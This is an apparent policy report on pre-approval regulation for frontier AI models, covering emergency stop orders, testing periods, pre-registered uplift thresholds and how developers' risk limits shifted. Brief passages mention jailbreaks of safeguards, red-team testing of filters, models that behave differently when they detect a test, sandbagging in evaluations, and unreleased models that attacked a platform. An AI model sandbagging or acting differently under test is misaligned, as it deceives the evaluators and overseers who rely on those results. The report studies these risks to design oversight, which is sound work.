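The figures make the test look more precise than it is. They set how large the threatened harm must be but, as TechSpot describes the draft, not how likely it must be. One judge might block a model with a 5% chance of causing such a disaster, while another might require a 50% chance. FDA officials have the same freedom when they apply the "may be effective" standard.

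The draft would protect developers against another letter like Lutnick's. A report of known, minor flaws that weaker models could also find would probably not have convinced a judge. Anthropic has an interest in such a rule because it received the letter. If the danger were real, though, the delay could be harmful. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but only if the government already has evidence to show them.

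*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let the government act before a court rules. Senior officials named in the law could order a developer to halt a model's development, internal use or release, or to recall it. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

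| | Who decides | What they must show | When a court hears the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug law's imminent hazard power | The health secretary | An imminent hazard to public health | After an expedited agency hearing, if the company appeals |
| Lutnick's June 2026 letter | The commerce secretary | No published standard | No hearing required beforehand |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | That the model could cause harm above a stated size | Before the model is stopped |
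| ARI's proposal | Named senior officials, then a judge | Substantial evidence of severe harm | The government must ask within 72 hours |

Under ARI's rule, the June order would have lapsed at 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June unless the government had gone to court. Officials would have had the weekend to examine Amazon's report and compare Fable 5 with weaker models, a comparison Anthropic had already begun that Friday. They might still have won an extension, but they would have had to show a judge more than they had shown Anthropic.

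ARI's version seems the better design for a real emergency, because a wrongful stop would set a developer back three days, while wrongly delaying a stop could do much more harm. An administration could abuse it by issuing one order after another, so a law would need to prevent officials from renewing an expired order on the same evidence. ARI also wants developers to write the conditions for stopping into their safety frameworks. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt until they settled it, so a doubtful result would count against release, as it does for a drug.

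An agreed scale for how bad a jailbreak is would also help. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. The scale doesn't yet have a score at which a developer must withdraw a model. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A stop order issued at that point would come too late for many of the victims.

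### A waiting period with exceptions

Emergency stops are easier to avoid if outsiders have had enough time to test the model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes the EU's code, under which at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for testing most of the worst risks. This is close to the 30 days in the June order. OpenAI gave the evaluator METR four weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, apparently the longest documented period for models of that time.

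A fixed waiting period would sometimes do harm. Suppose attackers are already exploiting a flaw in hospital software, and a new model on its fifth day of testing can repair it. Under a strict 30-day rule, the hospitals would have to wait another 25 days. A law could let an independent auditor waive the rest of the period for only that model and those hospitals, while testing continued.

Emergency use authorizations suggest what such a waiver should contain, although applying them to AI is an inference. The auditor would name the model, publish the reason, list the unfinished tests and set an end date. The end date matters because the Covid-19 declarations had none and lasted more than six years. Each waiver should cover only the named model, because a general exemption for "defensive" models would soon cover almost every model.

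Much would depend on who chose the auditor. Anthropic's draft bill lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the evaluators remain independent, but a developer in a hurry would look for an evaluator that grants waivers readily. In the last phase of ARI's plan, the developer picks one of the two examiners for each area of risk and the government assigns the other. Only the government's examiner should be able to shorten the wait.

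Even a full waiting period will miss some problems. Anthropic, two governments and several outside groups spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and Amazon's report still reached the government within three days of the launch. If a model has 100 million users and one in 1,000 spends an hour looking for a way past its filters, those users spend 100,000 hours in total. Vaccine trials miss rare reactions for much the same reason, because far more people get the vaccine after approval than during the trial.

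## Where does the comparison with drugs break down?

A waiting period gives testers time, but it protects people only if someone can refuse the release when the period ends. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as requiring a company to test its product, then using the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. Many rules do only one of these. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, made developers report some test results but gave nobody the power to block a model.

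Required tests and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other. A drug company runs its trials the way the FDA wants because it can't sell the drug otherwise. It also earns more from its newest products than from older ones, so it has reason to behave well with the agency that will review its next drug. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, applies the same reasoning to AI developers, whose best models soon fall behind newer ones.

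The US government has declined to create such a system. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said in July 2026 that the administration would not require formal licences, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

### Does AI meet the conditions?

Approval works for drugs partly because the regulator can identify the product. A drug is a molecule, and the law defines when it counts as new. For AI, regulators have mostly relied on the computing power used in training. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the 2023 US order required reports above 10^26, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that computing power used in pretraining has become a poor guide because developers now gain much more than before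 from reinforcement learning and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. A specialised model might also be dangerous in one field despite poor general scores.

AI therefore only partly meets this condition. That weakens any rule with a fixed computing limit, but a regulator can also pick out models by testing them, as the National Security Agency does under the June 2026 order.

The regulator also has to know which companies to watch. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so those developers are easy to find. But the businesses that build products on these models often add their own tools and safeguards, and they may know too little about the underlying model to test it properly. Drugs reach patients through licensed doctors and pharmacists, but AI has no comparable profession.

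Carpenter and Ezell thought that perhaps the most important obstacle was the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, how to measure it and what it usually leads to. The warning signs for AI have improved since 2024, though unevenly. Testers can now watch a model break into a practice network, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical after it produced working attacks on well-protected software. The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker, because so few novices in the laboratory trial finished the core tasks. The lesson from drug approval about setting a pass mark in advance therefore applies best to cyberattacks.

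Finally, the regulator has to be able to see the testing and development. A drug company needs permission to start a trial, and hospitals and ethics boards know about it. Even so, the FDA often loses track of what companies owe it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies (31%).

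An AI developer tests its model on its own computers, so it could run an evaluation ten times and report only one result. Large training runs are harder to hide, because data centre operators can see how much computing power a customer uses. But a regulator would need staff to follow up. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, at $15 million. The FDA collects more than that in fees from four new drug applications. Congress could close this gap by providing money and a legal right to inspect, so the gap weakens the comparison only for now.

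### Bystanders and attackers

A patient who takes a risky drug usually bears the risk, may get the benefit and can refuse. If a criminal uses an AI model to lock up a hospital's records, the hospital is harmed without having agreed to the risk. The families who wanted eteplirsen could argue that the risk was theirs to take, but an AI company and its customers can't make that argument for the hospital. This strengthens the case for having someone other than the developer set a limit on harm. Bystanders can also benefit from a model, for example when defenders use it to repair the hospital's software, so the limit still has to account for what people lose if a model isn't released.

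Unlike a drug's side effects, misuse of a model also involves people who search for weaknesses in its safeguards. Suppose testers try 1,000 ways to get past a model's filters and the filters stop 990 of them, or 99%. If one of the other ten methods works every time and somebody posts it online, everyone who copies it will succeed. An average success rate is therefore a bad pass mark for safeguards, however narrow its confidence interval. A better pass mark would depend on how long skilled testers need to find a reliable method and how much harm that method allows.

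Averages can mislead in uplift studies as well. If a model raises the success rate from 5% to 6%, it may have helped everyone slightly, or it may have taken one person in 100 from no chance to certain success. The second possibility is much more worrying, and a trial with 77 people using AI would probably include at most one or two such people. The drug lesson about large trials still holds, but it needs an extra group of capable, determined participants. (These are inferences from the arithmetic and not findings from a trial.)

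### Models that change after the test

A pill bought today contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial, but the AI system a customer uses may differ from the one that was tested. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three months. Even without a new version, a customer can train a model further or connect it to software that lets it do more.

The changes people make to AI systems also make it harder to learn from experience. Doctors can pool reports from thousands of patients because the patients all took the same drug. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an accident with one AI system may reveal little about another if people have modified the two in different ways.

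Drug regulators have a milder version of this problem. A company generally needs further approval for a new dose, and terfenadine became dangerous mainly when patients combined it with other medicines. The lesson that approval covers only the tested product therefore matters more for AI than for drugs, and one large test is much less likely to remain sufficient for years. A capability threshold remains valid through these changes better than a test result does. The ability to break into a power company's network is equally dangerous in every version, so the developer can keep the same threshold but has to measure the ability again.

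### Before release and after recall

A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but an AI model can do harm before it is released. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, and a thief can copy a model that its developer has never released. A check at the point of release is therefore not enough. The drug system also has an earlier check, because the FDA can object before the first volunteer takes a dose, and the risks from unreleased models strengthen the case for copying it.

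*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how governments might introduce oversight of large training runs in steps. Companies would first notify the government of these runs, and later submit a risk assessment covering the model's expected abilities, its security and the planned tests. Eventually they might need permission to start a run, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments.

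A bill before Congress would require government permission to train advanced AI models. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide what counts as "advanced" and adjust the definition over time, and that the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. An adjustable definition solves the problem of outdated computing limits, but it gives one official a great deal of discretion. Any official who decides before training must also judge a forecast because there is no model to test yet, whereas the FDA has animal results at the comparable stage.

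An AI model is sometimes easier to recall than a drug. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections that contained a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people died, and the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the bottles. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch off Fable 5 for every customer without collecting anything. The case for provisional approval with an end date is therefore stronger when a model runs only on computers the developer controls.

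The opposite is true if the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, because nobody can get the copies back. Accelerated approval depends on the regulator's power to withdraw a drug that fails its confirmatory trial. Published weights remove that power, so a developer should have to meet the full standard beforehand. It should also test the model without its safeguards, since users can often strip them out. (Both recommendations are inferences from the drug record.)

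### Disasters too rare to count

Suppose a regulator wanted to be 95% confident that a model had less than a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. By the rule of three, it would need 300 years of use without one, and no trial can run that long. More time wouldn't fully solve the problem because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, nobody knows whether AI risks can be given probabilities at all, and testers tend to examine dangers people have already imagined. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that imagining the end of the world doesn't by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

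This means drug safety statistics can't be applied directly to the worst AI outcomes. In some fields, regulators calculate risks that they can't measure by counting past cases. As *Certified Safe* describes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001, or one for every 10,000 launches. Engineers can calculate that number because they understand how debris falls and know where people live. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system might cause a pandemic.

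An AI threshold therefore has to be based on something that comes before a disaster, such as a model's abilities. Drug regulators do this when they limit changes in the QT interval instead of counting deaths. Their example applies less strongly to AI, because researchers have linked the QT interval to deaths, while the link between AI test scores and disasters is mostly guesswork.

Drug regulators also learned much of what they know from disasters. The 1937 poisonings led to the 1938 law that required companies to submit evidence of safety, and the birth defects caused by thalidomide led to the 1962 law that required evidence of effectiveness. Carpenter and Ezell favour learning about AI regulation gradually, through lighter rules and better tests, but concede that the most severe harms could be hard to recover from. Waiting to learn from those harms is a poor plan, so the case for setting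 limits early is stronger for AI than it was for drugs.

### The case against approval

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe", as drugs are. The White House soon appeared to soften this position, but critics still attacked the idea. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro objected that developers often build models in months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an online essay, contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months a model often lasts.

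Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, most of which go into discovery and trials. The FDA's review of the finished application usually takes six to ten months, which would still be far too slow for AI. If a model leads the field for a year, a ten-month review would take up most of that time, and a 30-day review about a twelfth. Slowness is therefore a reason to reject reviews as long as the FDA's, but not a review of a few weeks.

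The essay's best example of deadly delay is the beta blocker propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took until the 1970s to approve it for high blood pressure and chest pain. The essay attributes thousands of deaths a year to beta-blocker delays but does not name the studies behind that figure. A large toll is plausible because, in a later US trial of 3,837 heart attack survivors, 7.2% of those on propranolol died over about two years, compared with 9.8% on placebo.

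But an estimate that counts only the drugs that worked exaggerates the harm done by caution. Practolol, another beta blocker, went on sale in Britain in 1970 and damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings before its maker withdrew it. The FDA never approved it. The agency also kept thalidomide off the US market while the drug was causing thousands of birth defects abroad.

The essay's argument about incentives is stronger. The public blames officials when a drug they approved causes harm, but rarely when people die during a delay. Critics call these deaths the "invisible graveyard". An AI regulator would face the same temptation to keep asking for more tests. A legal deadline would help. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, wants decisions to be time-limited and reversible where possible.

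Approval may also favour large companies, which have the money for lawyers and long waits. Supporters of regulation accept this. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts and recommends an approval gate, but suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users. The objection is fairly weak while a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, because a few million more for approval would deter hardly anyone. It will get stronger as training gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that the cost of matching a model at the 10^26 limit would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If the limit stayed the same, the regulator would have to let dangerous models through or review models from many small firms.

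Castro's most serious objection is that a government that could hold up a company's models could use that power in an unrelated dispute, such as the one between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Sexton replies that the government already has such a veto, as it showed when it forced Fable 5 off the market in June. By Sexton's account, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but got no such order, although officials did ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 later that month.

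A formal power would be easier to use than an improvised one, but a law could require published criteria and reasons. The FDA's two-month rule for Covid-19 vaccines withstood a president's opposition partly because it was specific and public. Political pressure is therefore a reason to prefer a threshold fixed beforehand over a regulator with broad discretion.

Sexton also considers letting licensed private auditors do the checking, which might limit the White House's involvement. But the developers would pay them, and they would find it harder to get classified information. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, auditors would report imminent catastrophic risks to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a release whether to block it.

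National approval also can't stop people from downloading models published abroad, as Castro argues. Carpenter and Ezell accept that common international rules matter more for AI than for medicines, but they note that Europe, which once had laxer drug rules, moved towards the stricter American ones. A country that can't prevent a dangerous ability can still delay it, which gives defenders time to repair their systems.

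The last objection is that a model produces speech, and the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to require permission before publication. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval regulation would still be constitutional. A rule about whether a model can break into computers would probably be easier to defend in court than one about the opinions it expresses, but this is a guess.

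Castro would rather give CAISI more money, keep testing voluntary and repair the insecure software that attackers already exploit. Those steps are worth taking under any system. Sexton also wants more money for CAISI, at least $100 million a year, but adds that a developer can withdraw from voluntary tests at any time.

### Approval modelled on aircraft

*Certified Safe* borrows mainly from the FAA's certification of new aircraft designs. Its imagined regulator would be involved from the planning stage, so much of the paperwork would happen while the model trains.

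| Stage | What the developer provides | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Expected computing power | Whether the model needs certification |
| Before training | The design, predicted abilities, and safety and security measures | Whether training may begin |
| During training | Test results at set points and a plan of experiments | What the model must satisfy before release, and whether to pause training |
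| Before release | Evidence for each requirement | Whether and where the developer may release the model |
| After release | Repeat tests and incident reports | Whether to suspend or revoke permission |

Aircraft certification suits AI better than a drug trial does in two ways. It allows for unfamiliar features, for which the regulator adds "special conditions" (the Airbus A380 had 32), and it requires new tests after significant changes. But if it were applied to AI, the regulator would finish its list of requirements after seeing some of the model's results. That is looser than pre-specification in a drug trial, though the developer would not write the list alone.

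Aircraft rules can be precise because engineers understand how planes fail. Emergency lights, for example, must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody can yet write a complete list of such rules for AI, or reliably show that a model meets them. It counts these among five deep problems, along with secret use of a model inside the company, outdated computing limits and the drawbacks of delay. Regulating AI like aircraft instead of drugs would therefore improve the timetable, but nobody would yet know everything to require or how to test for it reliably.

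Companies have also cheated certification systems or won exemptions from them. Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from a requirement on crew alerts and covered up what it knew about unsafe systems, and two crashes killed 346 people. Volkswagen deliberately put software in 11 million cars that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. An AI model may also act differently when it detects a test, even if its developer didn't intend it to. A Volkswagen employee eventually told regulators about the software. *Certified Safe* recommends protecting whistleblowers and having officials repeat a secret sample of the developer's experiments.

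Delays in aircraft certification have drawbacks too. Manufacturers often face unpredictable and inconsistent reviews, according to the NBAA, a business aviation association. In June 2026 the FAA proposed updating its standards for large aircraft so that fewer designs would need special conditions or exemptions, which it expects to save time and money. The FAA can do this because new airliners closely resemble earlier ones. An AI regulator would probably have to write new conditions for almost every major model, at least for the first few years.

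## What would an AI threshold fixed in advance look like?

Even without a regulator, a developer could write down before a test which results would stop a release. The plan below is an illustration that no developer or regulator has adopted. Its numbers are examples to show the arithmetic and are not recommendations about how much risk to accept.

### Novices, a harmless task and a limit of ten points

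Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would help people with no laboratory training make a biological weapon. It can't test that directly, so it chooses a harmless task that takes similar skills, such as keeping a batch of ordinary cells alive. It recruits novices and randomly assigns them to two groups. One group can use the internet and the model, with the model's misuse filters switched off, and the other can use only the internet. The primary endpoint is the share of each group that completes the task within two working days.

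Suppose 20% of participants succeed without the model. The developer sets the limit at ten extra percentage points, so the model passes only if the trial rules out an increase to 30% or more. This means the one-sided 97.5% upper confidence bound on the difference must be below ten points. A model that adds exactly ten points then has a one in forty chance of passing by luck, the same chance that a useless drug has in an ordinary trial.

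If the model gives no help, the developer needs about 251 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. The usual formula for the group size is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1². The 1.96 comes from the 97.5% level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of passing, and the 0.1 is the limit. Because the formula squares the limit, halving it to five percentage points quadruples the size of each group, to about 1,004.

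Suppose 50 of the 251 people without the model succeed. The model passes only if at most 57 of the 251 people with it succeed, which keeps the upper bound on the difference just under ten points. The observed difference therefore has to be less than about three points, and a model that really raises the success rate by three points would fail about half the time. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need about 540 people per group.

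A developer that recruits only 75 people per group can't pass even if the model appears to give no help. If 15 people in each group succeed, the estimated difference is zero, but the upper bound is 12.8 points. Under this rule, a small trial makes it harder for the developer to pass, as it does for a drug company.

A limit in percentage points also has a weakness, because it is easier to meet when the task is very hard. In the 2025 laboratory trial, only about 6% of novices finished the core tasks, with or without AI. By the same kind of arithmetic, that trial ruled out a gain of more than about seven points and would have met a ten-point limit with 77 people using AI. Yet its data were compatible with models more than doubling the success rate. The trial should therefore be void if the success rate in the internet-only group falls outside a range stated in the plan, such as 15% to 30%.

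The threshold should also void the trial if too many participants give up. If a third of each group never seriously tries, a real gain of ten points would appear as less than seven.

### Controls, retests and safeguards

A third group of 251 people gets the internet and an expert's written guide, as a positive control. Suppose the guide raised the success rate from 20% to 35% in a pilot. If it works as well in the trial, the researchers have about a 97% chance of detecting the difference. If they don't detect it, the trial is void, however little the model seemed to help. As in the heart-rhythm test, the control's effect shouldn't be much larger than these 15 percentage points. The researchers also need separate evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging, because the positive control doesn't test for that.

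Next, the plan has to limit retests. A model that adds exactly ten points should fail, but if each trial gives it a 5% chance of passing by luck, it has about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five trials (1 − 0.95⁵). At the stricter 2.5% level used here, that chance is still about 12%. The developer should therefore register every trial before it starts, report all of them, and allow itself at most one retest. To keep the total chance of a lucky pass at 2.5%, it can allow a 1.25% chance in each of the two trials, which raises the group size from 251 to about 304. If the developer adjusts the model after a failed trial and tests it again, the failure stays on the record, because trivial adjustments would otherwise allow unlimited retests.

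If the model fails, the developer may still release it with stronger safeguards, but those safeguards need their own test. Suppose testers make 300 attempts, drawn at random from a list of methods and forbidden requests, and all of them fail. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of such attempts could succeed. This assumes the attempts are independent. If the testers instead use 30 methods ten times each, and each method either always works or never does, the test is equivalent to only 30 independent attempts, and up to about 10% of methods could work.

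Attackers also look for the one method that works rather than choosing at random, so the plan could add a second test. Skilled outsiders would get 500 hours, and the safeguards would fail if anyone found a single reliable way around them.

The remaining rules concern who may do what with the results.

| Question | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| What follows a miss or a void trial? | No release until stronger safeguards have passed both of their tests |
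| How can the developer change the plan? | By publishing a marked-up copy with reasons; changes made after a trial begins apply only to the next one |
| When does the plan expire? | After six months, or earlier if the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools |
| Who decides whether the model passed? | An outside examiner; the team releasing the model has no vote |

Developers already do some of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes what changed in its policy since the previous report, including new wording for two thresholds. The outside examiner is further from current practice. The evaluator METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. METR worked unpaid and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR was "uncertain" but thought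 it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. An evaluator who gives a judgment in words can consider evidence that doesn't fit a formula, such as METR's interview with an Anthropic researcher. But a reader can't tell what evidence would have led METR to the opposite conclusion. METR also did not decide whether Anthropic could release the model.

### METR's protocol of 2024

METR had earlier tried to write something much closer to a pass mark, publishing an example protocol in 2024 for testing whether a model could carry out harmful work on its own. Testers would give the model tasks that take a person from one minute to 256 hours and combine its success rates into one score, measured in hours. The developer would raise the score to allow for capabilities others might later draw out of the model, then compare it with limits set beforehand.

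The protocol handled uncertainty much as the worked example did. If the 95% confidence interval included the limit, the developer could rerun all the tasks, with a correction for stopping early, until the interval fell below the limit. Otherwise, the developer had to treat the model as over the limit.

METR proposed only one limit of its own, one hour, as a very cautious starting point. It thought that releasing a model that scored below one hour, or training a successor with four times the computing power, was unlikely to create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. METR did not feel able to defend any higher limit. It suggested that developers set their first limits low and pause to build better tests if a model exceeded them, since expensive precautions might turn out to be unnecessary.

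METR recognised that this response creates a problem, because a developer that has just missed its limit will be under pressure to write new tests that its model can pass. METR wanted independent experts, and the public where possible, to examine any new tests. The illustrative plan is stricter. The miss stands and a new test counts only for the next trial, so the plan is more likely to hold back a safe model because of a bad test.

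### How Anthropic's numbers changed

Few developers have run uplift trials with people. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven companies that had run one, though OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with 100 people the year before. Anthropic has also published numerical limits for some of its trials in its models' system cards.

| Model and date | Limit for the trial | Result |
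|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Notable if above 2 times, or if plans average fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 | 1.97 times; 5.8 errors |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Notable if plans average fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of 18 | 4.3 errors |
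| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | No numerical limit reported | Moderate to high uplift at most steps; every plan had critical gaps |

In the Opus 4 trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each with a margin of 13 points. The ratio of the two scores, 2.53, was below the acceptable limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

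A confidence bound would have led to the same decision. Anthropic doesn't define the margin of 13 points in its description of the trial. The upper bound on the ratio is anywhere from about 3.6 to 7.6, depending on whether the margin is a standard deviation, a 95% interval or a standard error, but it is above 2.8 in every case. The definition does matter for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 1.70 times the control group and which Anthropic cleared. Its upper bound is about 2.5, which passes, if the margin is a standard deviation, but about 3.0, which fails, if it is a 95% interval.

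A more basic problem was that no model could have reached the upper limit of five times. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative limit, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two scores, because the largest possible gain was 0.75. Anyone who sets a limit should first check that a dangerous model could cross it.

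Six months later, Anthropic wrote that it had "pre-registered" the limits for Opus 4.5, though its account of the trial doesn't cite a public registration. This time biologists with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. The model came within 2% of the limit on the ratio. Anthropic called the limits highly conservative because even one critical error would probably make a protocol useless. It also warned that it might change them.

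By April 2026 the limit had changed. Anthropic described a similar trial of Mythos Preview in which the limit on critical errors had fallen from 4.5 to 1.8 and become a "benchmark of notable capability" instead of a threshold. Participants with the model averaged 4.3 errors, which would have crossed the old limit but did not reach the new one. Anthropic's explanation was that the task used a known, published protocol. The new limit may well be better, because a plan with four fatal errors still fails. But Anthropic's account of the trial doesn't mention the old limit, so a reader would have to compare two long documents to discover that the verdict depended on the change.

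The trial was also small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and six using only the internet. Anthropic had something like a positive control for a related exercise, in which biologists tried to construct catastrophe scenarios. No participant produced a plan without serious flaws, but experts consistently could. So the task was possible, but the trial might still have missed a modest amount of help.

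Anthropic also changed the limit in its test of whether models can design DNA that gets past the security checks of companies that make DNA to order. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic defined high concern as getting past every screening method for at least one of ten viruses or other pathogens. In the card for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, it required success for all ten. Anthropic had come to doubt that the test measured anything useful and planned to drop it, so the change probably made little practical difference. The September card describes an update to a different test "for transparency" but doesn't mention that this limit changed.

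Discretion sometimes made Anthropic more cautious. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, just below the 0.80 that would count as notable. Anthropic attributed the score to shorter answers that left out details the graders rewarded, and did not treat it as evidence that the model was less dangerous than its predecessors.

Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic had said beforehand that only a score below 0.6 would by itself rule out the ability to replace a junior researcher, and that a higher score would lead to "closer scrutiny". It then relied partly on a survey of 18 of its own staff, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher. They may well have been right, since the tasks were short compared with a researcher's job. Anthropic broke no rule, but it had not committed itself to what the scrutiny would have to show. That left the decision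 to its discretion, with evidence supplied by its own employees.

Thresholds defined in words have also moved. In April 2026, Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons applied to models that could "significantly help" capable groups develop new ones. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making such groups more productive. It said it had meant something much stronger and would probably revise the text. Under the version in force by September, a model crosses the threshold only if it can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic announced that it intended to change the wording, and the new version is clearer, but it settled what the threshold meant after it had a model that arguably crossed it.

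Since then, Anthropic has relied less on numbers in its decisions about biological risk. The September card allows the company to skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, explains in words why the model falls short of the higher biological threshold, but it still uses a figure for AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress.

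### Amazon's rule puts the burden of proof on the evaluator

Amazon's study of attack planning fixed its thresholds in advance and was much larger than Anthropic's trials. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants. They defined who counted as a non-expert, what the plans had to cover and how graders should score them. They counted a model as giving material uplift only if the improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10% of the range of the score. Both conditions had to hold for people who wrote a plan with the model from scratch and for people who used it to improve an existing plan.

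These conditions guard well against false alarms, but they require the study to prove that the model helps, whereas in the worked example the developer has to rule that out. This makes a large difference when groups are small. Amazon had four kinds of weapon to cover, so it typically compared about 45 people who had the model from the start with about 90 who didn't. Suppose a study of that size used the yes-or-no task from the example, and the model really raised success from 20% to 30%. The increase would be statistically significant only about one time in four, even before the Bonferroni correction. The other three times, Amazon's rule would clear the model, which would have only a one in forty chance of passing the illustrative plan.

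Amazon's study was more sensitive than this comparison suggests, because several experts graded each plan on detailed scales, which yields more information than a single yes or no. It found material uplift for radiological weapons. Amazon then trained the model further, strengthened its filters and retested it against the same criteria, which it no longer exceeded. This was better than changing the criteria. But where a rule requires proof of uplift, passing a retest is weak evidence that the uplift is gone unless the retest is large.

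For another part of its framework, Amazon set its limits by counting how often plotters in databases of past plots had managed to use a weapon. This gives the numbers a basis outside the company, but the records are thin. For two of the four kinds of weapon, they contained no attack as large as those in the study, so Gupta and colleagues used smaller attacks to set the limit.

The study also shows that the illustrative trial is feasible. If Amazon had split all 527 people into two groups for a single trial, each group would have had more than the 251 people the trial needs.

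### Registering a test that must stay secret

If a developer publishes its test questions in advance, a model may learn the answers, and some questions about weapons are dangerous in themselves. The developer can still publish the pass mark, the number of participants and the rule for retests, and give the questions to an outsider who later confirms that the developer used them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends something similar for reporting results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed this standard with 23 experts from governments, AI companies and other organisations. It is mainly for automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer would show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

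Under the standard, a report should state what results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. It should include how many times the developer ran each test and how uncertain the scores are. It should also state what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong and whether the developer registered this beforehand. Finally, it should include how long staff had to interpret the results before the release and whether they disagreed.

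These requirements would have exposed most of the changes in Anthropic's limits. But the standard covers only the quality of the report. A developer could follow it perfectly and still use a test that is far too easy to pass, or register nothing, as long as it disclosed that.

The case for registration is in one respect stronger for AI than for drugs, because AI tests are so easy to repeat. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that rerunning an experiment on an AI model may take seconds and cost pennies, and that researchers can vary the model, the wording of the instructions, the settings and the way they count refusals. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment to test whether showing a model a number pulls its later estimates towards that number, as happens with people. Depending on the version, the effect was strong, absent or reversed.

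Vaccaro's template is meant for research on how models behave, and applying it to release decisions is an inference. An academic usually hopes to find an effect, while a developer testing for danger hopes not to, so the developer might choose instructions that make its model perform badly. The template would make this harder because researchers would record the exact version of the model, the full instructions, the computing budget, the main outcome and the rule for interpreting it. They would also disclose how many versions of the instructions they had tried beforehand.

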